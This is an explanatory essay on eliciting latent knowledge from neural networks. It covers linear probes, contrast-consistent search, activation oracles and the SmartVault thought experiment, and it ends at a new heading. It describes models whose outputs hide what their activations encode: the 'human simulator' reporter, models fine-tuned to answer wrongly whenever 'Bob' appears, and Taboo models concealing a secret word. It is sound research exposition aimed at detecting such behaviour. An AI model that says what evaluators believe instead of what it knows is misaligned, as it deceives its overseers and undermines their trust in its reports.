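# Can a Neural Network's Internal Knowledge Be Read Directly, and Does Elicitation Research Matter for Near-Term Systems?

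## What it means for a neural network to know something it does not say

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety research problem of getting a trained neural network to report its latent knowledge, meaning information that it has computed or stored but that its output does not reveal. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple, partly imagined example. A language model is asked what happens when you break a mirror and answers that you get seven years of bad luck. When asked whether this is true, it replies that it is only a superstition. The model already had the correct information when it first answered, but its training had rewarded it for predicting how texts continue, and texts about broken mirrors often continue with the bad luck.

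Some researchers think that people can read such knowledge directly from the numbers inside a network. Others think that it is harder to extract, and some doubt that the research matters much for the systems now in use. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what those numbers are and what it could mean to say that a network "knows" anything.

### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The network first converts the input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the training examples, and afterwards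 they normally stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that each layer computes for a particular input. When a language model processes a recipe and then a contract, its activations change but its weights stay the same.

Large language models have a great many parameters and activations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of language models, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The model has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token as it moves through the network. One such list per layer makes about 437,000 activations for each token, excluding the intermediate values inside the layers.

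Anyone who has the model's files can inspect all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and points out that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". This is because training kept whatever weights produced good outputs, without labeling what any of the numbers meant. The three-thousandth number in layer 40 may track sarcasm, French grammar, a little of both, or nothing that has a name.

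Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, made the same point with a picture of a lion. They printed it twice, once as a photograph and once as the raw bytes of the file. The bytes hold at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person who had to decide whether to run. Behind the joke is a theorem, the data processing inequality. If a network computes Y from an input X, and then Z from Y alone, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does:

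I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this measure, the later layers of an image classifier contain no more information about the image than the pixels did. The layers change the form of that information so that a very simple calculation can extract a fact such as "there is a lion here". Containing information somewhere is too weak a definition of knowing to be useful, because the image file also contains the information that there is a lion, and nobody would say that the file knows this.

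### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer and estimates how likely it is that some statement about the input is true. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since they take measurements without influencing the thing they measure. The formula for a yes-or-no question is

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

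The a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's own weights (one for each activation), and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a layer might have only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe might have weights 0.8, 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.2. The sum is then 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the probe gives the statement a 60% chance of being true.

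To train a probe to detect whether a sentence is true, for example, researchers collect sentences they have already labelled true or false, run each through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit the w's and b so that p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones, leaving the network unchanged. Next they test the probe on sentences they did not use for fitting, because a layer with thousands of activations gives the probe thousands of weights, enough to memorise a small training set. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe that overfits in this way would be meaningless.

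The restriction to a weighted sum is deliberate. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) explain in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to nothing recognisable in the network. A linear probe can succeed only if the network's earlier layers have already put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time, while a probe after the last block of layers was wrong 31% of the time. The error fell at nearly every step in between.

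Researchers often report a probe's success as its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false statements the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs (0.6 and 0.4 are both below 0.7), so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so anyone using a probe as an alarm has to choose the cutoff between "true" and "false" separately.

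### Measuring the gap between knowing and saying

Researchers can use a ranking measure of this kind to compare what a model's activations reveal with what its answers reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Inside-Out* for three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 factual questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They defined the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

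An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write the answer, or to write "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues took their internal score from a linear probe on the model's activations. They speak of hidden knowledge only where the internal score beats every external score they tried. This is a sensible requirement, since a gap could otherwise come from a badly posed question.

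On average, the probe's relative advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

In one of the study's examples, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, though "Volvo", which also counted as correct, did. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, but the scores were less impressive: "Volvo Buses" got 0.465, "Volvo" got 0.080, and the best wrong answer, "BMW Group", got 0.065. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones. Here, "knows" means little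 more than that the model's activations favour the correct answers over the alternatives.

### The SmartVault and the ELK problem

Gekhman and colleagues could check the answers against a database of correct ones. The problem is harder when people cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this harder version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe.

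"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, people (or a model trained on their judgements) rate the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence with the best rating.

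Some of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the footage. Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, as in Astral Codex Ten's version of the trick. The footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the owner rates it highly. A plan that allows this scores as well as one that stops the thief, and if it is easier to find, the search will select it, even if no one built the vault with bad intentions.

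The predictor, however, must model what happens in the room. If the thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, the predictor has to represent that the diamond is gone in order to predict the footage after the rip. This is why we say the predictor "knows" about the theft even though the footage before the rip looks normal. The owner wants to know, before the vault acts, whether the diamond is still there.

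An obvious remedy is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues do not object to that, but they point out that it may break down once a system's plans become sophisticated enough, and they dislike the prospect of an arms race between an owner and the owner's own security system. They ask for a general solution instead. Start with a model trained for some ordinary task. A solution to ELK is a modified model, and a way to train it, such that

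- it performs the original task about as well and about as fast, for a similar amount of computation in training;
- it also answers questions in natural language;
- it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer.

The quotation marks are in the original. Christiano and colleagues list informal criteria for knowing rather than defining it, and they consider only clear-cut questions of fact, like the one about the diamond.

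### The direct translator and the human simulator

The natural first attempt is to attach a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions. People supply the correct answers for cases simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they cannot judge.

This training could produce two quite different reporters. A direct translator answers from the predictor's internal representation of the situation. If the predictor tracks what lies at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and converts it into terms a person would use, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator ignores nearly all of that representation and answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. The table compares the two.

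| What happens | What the person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief covers the lens, and the tape is visible | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief covers the lens without leaving a trace | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

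People can label the cases in the first three rows correctly, and the two reporters agree on them. A careful team leaves cases like the last row out of the training set because it has no reliable label for them. Both reporters then fit the training data perfectly, so the data favours neither. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has reason to be confident that training would not produce the human simulator, and the outcome depends largely on how hard the translation is. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

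Systematic mistakes in the labels break the tie between the two reporters in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that the training set has 10,000 cases and that in three of them a hidden trick fooled the person who wrote the label. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the three false ones. The direct translator gives the true answer in those three cases and so matches only 9,997. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. Random slips do not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them. The simulator can reproduce systematic errors because they follow from how people see and reason, which it models.

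Christiano and colleagues think this part of the problem is manageable. One could penalise an answer only where a person is confident that another is clearly better, or train a second model to point out how the person might be wrong. One could also search for the few training cases that decide the outcome and recheck them. They estimate that if the direct translator needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They worry more about the tie, which would remain even if every label were perfect.

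*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction from the diamond example to language models. Its hypothesis is that a model's internal features may track the truth while its outputs fit whatever an evaluator can observe.

### Presence, use and recovery

Claims that a network "knows" something run together three questions that need separate evidence.

A linear probe with a high AUC on fresh examples is good evidence that a network's activations contain the information the probe was trained to detect, in a form that is easy to extract. But it does not establish that the network learned that information. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before the network itself had been trained. Although its weights were random, the probes' error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on the output of its layers. The information came from the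 image, and the random layers happened to spread it out in a way that made it easier to extract.

**Does the network use the information it holds?** Goel and colleagues gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong intermediate result inserted into the earlier working. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five variants, so information about the error was present. But among the corrupted problems, the same probe's score predicted whether the model would recover or give a wrong final answer with an AUC close to chance. This doesn't quite prove that the models ignored the information, because a probe that gives nearly every corrupted problem a high score has little variation left with which to predict anything. Researchers can settle this only by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes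 too.

The probes described so far all learned from labelled examples, so they do not show whether people can recover a network's knowledge without already having the answer. In the SmartVault, the cases where the owner needs help are the ones people cannot label. A probe fitted to human labels is a very small reporter, so it has the same ambiguity. It may have found the activations that track whether the diamond is there, or those that track whether a person watching the footage would think so. Testing on held-out examples cannot distinguish the two, because those examples also come from cases that people could label. A fair test needs cases where the researchers know the truth but the labels they give the probe do not contain it.

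## The view that a network's knowledge can be read directly

People who hold this view usually begin with how much access they have to a network. A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of a living person's neurons, and cannot rerun a thought with one neuron changed. Anyone who has a network's files can record every activation, then rerun the same input with any activation changed to see how the output differs.

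Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give this access as one reason for optimism in their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, which he thinks is much too low. They write that "AIs are white boxes", arguing that developers can inspect and change anything inside a network at almost no cost, whereas people can influence one another only from the outside, for instance through rewards and punishments.

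The essay is mainly about control and does not claim that activations are easy to understand. The forum post *quick takes on ai is easy to control* objected that having a network's weights is far from understanding them, and Pope replied that the white-box argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability research. But access does allow controlled experiments. Researchers can propose a way of reading the activations, test it on thousands of inputs, and then alter the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. Belrose also co-wrote one of the main studies of this kind, on the "quirky" models described below.

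### Truth probes

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded, replayed and altered activations in LLaMA-2 models to find out whether language models represent truth. They tested the models on simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words.

They first looked for where a model might represent truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements about cities, each followed by the correct label, TRUE or FALSE. A third statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", had no label. They then ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the third statement true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times. In each run they replaced the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones, let the model finish, and recorded how far its answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

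The answer shifted when Marks and Tegmark replaced activations at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), or the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. They hypothesized that the activations at the end of the statement represent whether it is true, so they trained their probes there.

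They compared ordinary linear probes with a simpler kind, the mass-mean probe. To make one, you average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a statement's activations minus the average over the whole dataset, and θ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones, and half the dataset's statements are true. Then θ is (2, 1) and the overall average is (2, 0.5). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1.5) gives x = (0.5, 1), so θ · x = 2 and p is about 0.88.

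Researchers usually fit linear probes with logistic regression, which chooses the direction that best separates the training examples. That direction can differ from the one the network uses to represent truth. For example, statements about cities might also vary in how famous the city is, and the direction for fame might overlap with the direction for truth. Logistic regression then adjusts the probe's direction to cancel the interference from fame, which helps it classify the examples but moves it away from the truth direction.

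Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters. This held for every fitting method. The two subjects have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false.

Still, a probe might detect how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true, since language models calculate probabilities and true sentences are often more probable. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended with either the model's most likely next word or its 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where the more probable sentences are often false. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris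 is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false.

The next experiment tested whether the models use the direction a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation of false statements in the training set would raise its probe score to that of the average activation of true ones.

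Marks and Tegmark scored the change as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.59. The effect is (0.59 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table gives some of the effects they measured.

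| Probe's training text | Fitting method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
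| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean directions had far larger effects than those from logistic regression, even though both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe has found. The mass-mean results are good evidence that these models use something closely related to truth when they label statements.

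The last row makes it harder to say that this something is truth itself. That probe was trained without truth labels and was bad at classifying statements as true or false, yet its direction had an effect of 0.70. This may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions. They also used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In the SmartVault, that is the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator.

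These experiments used LLaMA-2, which is now several generations old. Later probe results are mixed. Gekhman and colleagues report results that support the view, but the results from Goel and colleagues don't settle whether models use what a probe detects.

### Contrast-consistent search

Truth probes need labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

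The researchers take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). They run both versions through the model and record the activations.

The most obvious difference between the two versions is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Suppose one activation is 7 and 5 for the "Yes" versions of two questions, and 1 and 3 for the "No" versions. The averages are 6 and 2, so normalising removes the large gap between the words and leaves +1 and −1 for "Yes" and −1 and +1 for "No". If the correct answers are "Yes" and then "No", the true version of each question now has a positive value and the false version a negative one.

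They then fit a linear probe, which gives each version a probability p of being true. With no labels to match, they choose the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises a pair whose probabilities do not add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Here is the loss for four possible outputs on one pair:

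| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 1.13 |

The method answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

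CCS can sort answers into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group is true. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used a little labelled information. They also describe a way to avoid this in principle, using statements joined by "and".

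"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) with six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and adjusting its answers for any bias towards one option. A logistic regression probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking and the labelled probe. CCS did nearly 13 percentage points better than asking for T5, but about 2 points worse for RoBERTa.

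Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have encoded correct answers that it did not give, though the prefix may have lowered its accuracy simply because it was unusual text. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. They did not test models that were actively deceiving anyone.

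This method uses no human labels, so the probe cannot copy human labelling errors. But properties other than truth are also consistent under negation, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after normalising may not be the knowledge researchers want.

### Models that err when Bob is in the prompt

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can answer correctly but give wrong answers to certain prompts, which allows a fair test of these methods. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They then took eight language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one (trained it a little further on new examples) on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models.

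Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Shown "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer False for Alice and True for Bob. In another dataset, where the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

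Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could therefore fit the training data by tracking either one. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that here the alternative to truth is the model's own output instead of a person's belief. On Bob's prompts the two answers can differ, so those prompts can show which one a probe tracks.

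In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth, but in the later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. A user who had no labels for Bob's prompts could not choose a layer by looking at the results on those prompts. The researchers therefore fixed a rule that uses only the kind of data the probe trained on. They took the earliest layer where the probe's AUC minus 0.5 was at least 95% of the same figure for the best layer.

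To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

(AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor)

The floor is the performance of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the performance of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of statements like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's.

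They then made the test harder by training the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where a person can check simple cases but needs help with difficult ones. On average, the best probe now had an AUC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. Results varied widely between subjects, with the same method recovering 88% for multiplication but only 40% for science questions.

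Very little of the shortfall came from missing information. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, its AUC was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, but those answers were harder to find with a probe trained on other prompts.

CCS did less well. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions at once, even though its main attraction was that it could train on unlabelled questions. It also depended heavily on wording. Its recovery on one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 67% to about zero when the question templates varied. However, the labelled probes switched to tracking the model's output in later layers, but CCS rarely did. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a labelled method that also rarely switched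 could do better than either.

They also tried a method that only flags anomalies. They recorded the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new prompt's scores departed from this pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95, though it was fitted without any examples of Bob's behaviour. An owner of the SmartVault could use something like this to reject plans without knowing what was wrong with them.

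I put more weight on these experiments than on the CCS results, because the researchers knew both the truth and the false answer that each model had learned. But the models were small, and brief fine-tuning had taught them to switch to wrong answers when a single trigger word appeared. A model that learned over a long training run to say what its evaluators believe might not keep the truth in such an accessible form. Newer methods still build on the finding. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, cites it among the evidence for latent knowledge and tries to recover such knowledge by training a second persona within the model.

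### Decoders that put activations into words

A probe detects only the property its trainers chose. Someone who doesn't know what hidden knowledge to look for would prefer to ask open questions, and several groups have trained language models to answer such questions from a model's activations.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, prompted a model to behave in a recognisable way, for example by telling it to be a pirate and then asking "What color is the sky?" They recorded the model's activations and had another language model write questions and answers about its behaviour. One question was about the model's goal, and the answer was to sail the seven seas. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the original model, to answer these questions correctly when the recorded activations were inserted into its first layer in place of ordinary text.

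The decoder could have found the answer just by recovering the words of the pirate instruction from the activations. To discourage this, in some of the 16,732 training examples the researchers gave it only the activations for the question about the sky. Those activations still carry traces of the instruction, because the model's processing of each word depends on the words before it.

The decoder was 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes on questions about stored facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Pan and colleagues also tested it on hidden instructions. In one case, a model had been told to play the mathematician Claude Shannon and wrote a sentence about a codebreaker. When asked about the character's most famous discovery, the decoder named information theory, though a reader of the conversation might easily have guessed that the character was Alan Turing. On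 this test, the decoder was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which was given the user's message and the model's reply. Pan and colleagues report that their method improves as models get larger.

*LatentQA* tested its decoder on tasks fairly close to its training. A year later, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders on about a million examples and tested them on much less familiar tasks. The training data combined three tasks: answering the questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations alone.

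An activation oracle receives a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h, after rescaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length ‖h‖ is 5. If v is (0, 20), rescaling it to the same length gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). The rescaling keeps unusually large activations from overwhelming the oracle and unusually small ones from disappearing.

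One test used 20 models fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but must never state it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it deflected a request for the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models followed hidden instructions given to them in encoded form. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle was not trained on activations from any of these fine-tuned models.

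These are large improvements on earlier ways of reading, but they do not always beat questioning the model. On one of the three tests with secrets, the researchers did better by writing the beginning of a message, such as "The secret is", and letting the model complete it. In a further experiment, without secrets, they taught models facts about 100 fictional people and asked the oracles about them. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models got more than 80% right.

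Karvonen and colleagues observe that the oracles also often make confident wrong guesses, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes two more problems. Some answers are too vague to be wrong, and an oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation, in which case anyone could get the same answer by reading the text.

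Some of the poor results came from the scoring. On a task about detecting flattery, one oracle had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, because it answered "No" almost regardless of the question. But its AUC, based on the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No", was 0.83, so the oracle itself computed useful information that its answers didn't reflect.

Bauer and colleagues rewrote the training questions so that the surrounding text would not give away the answers, and supplied activations from several layers instead of one. On their new benchmark, where guessing scores 0, these and smaller changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracles still often invented details. A simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the Taboo models, with activations from a single token, this raised accuracy from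 46.6% to 94.3%, but it left answers for only 19.4% of cases. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes, so there is little reason to use an oracle if you know what you are looking for and have labels. Its advantage is with open questions, such as why a model abandoned one line of reasoning for another.

A decoder trained on questions and answers is a reporter in the ELK sense, and it may be inaccurate on kinds of cases that its training data doesn't cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this problem among the technical challenges for *LatentQA*.

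In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduced a way to train a decoder without any answers. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. The researchers report that AI agents using these descriptions beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. However, the training does not directly check whether a description is true, so a false sentence would earn the same reward as a true one if the second model could rebuild the activation from it equally well.

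## The view that its knowledge cannot simply be read off

The methods described so far all give answers in human terms, such as "true", "false" or an English sentence. They work only if something inside the network corresponds to those terms closely enough to translate. Sceptics usually accept that the network contains the information, but they doubt that a simple translation always exists, or that anyone would recognise the right one.

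### When a network divides up the world differently

In this field, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to model the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between two ontologies. Christiano and colleagues illustrate such a mismatch by supposing that the SmartVault's predictor and its owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probabilities for one variable depend on the value of another.

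The owner's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, and its value is whatever is there. To translate, a program searches the positions for the diamond, then checks which of the owner's locations includes its position. If the vault takes up the positions where x, y and z are all between 0 and 10, a diamond at (4, 7, 1) translates to "inside the SmartVault".

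This is easy even if the predictor has millions of variables, because one short rule works for every position. But the rule relies on the predictor having a value that means "diamond". If the variables recorded only which atom is at each position, the translator would need a test for which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond. If the variables described physical fields, it would also have to work out where the atoms are.

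Christiano and colleagues find such physical examples useful for thinking but unlikely in practice. They also imagine a system that predicts events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any one person believes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the internal variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. When they wrote in 2021, large language models already contained many computations that nobody recognised, and Christiano and colleagues thought some might have no short explanation.

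Researchers found a mild mismatch between how a small network represented information and how they first probed for it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions a model trained on Othello games that seemed to represent the board in a non-linear way, which later researchers disputed. The original probes tested whether each disc was black or white. A linear probe did well once researchers thought of a simple translation, testing instead whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

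Considerable evidence suggests that such differences are often small. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. They add that neural networks seem to contain many human concepts, and that engineers can successfully combine parts of different networks. They conclude that minds and networks converge on similar concepts by default, at least to a large extent. Because this evidence does not guarantee convergence, they looked for conditions that would guarantee it.

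Suppose a person and an AI assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, which we can call H for the person and A for the AI. A hidden variable explains the connection if, once you know its value, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. For the person's variable, this means

P(X₁, X₂ | H) = P(X₁ | H) · P(X₂ | H)

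Now suppose you could also work out the person's variable from either observation alone:

H = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know the temperature, the state of one chunk gives no further information about the other.

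Under these conditions, the AI's variable must determine the person's. Once A is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are as well. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of A therefore goes with exactly one value of H. You could calculate the temperature from the AI's model of the gas, however unfamiliar that model is. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee, and that it holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

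The theorem helps less with the SmartVault. Suppose the two observations are footage from two cameras. Either camera normally shows whether the diamond is there, but a clever thief can fool both. If such thefts are rare, the conditions still hold approximately, but the approximate guarantee allows the translation to fail in a small share of cases, and those cases could be the thefts. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, and that translation might be too complicated for anyone to find.

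### Narrow elicitation

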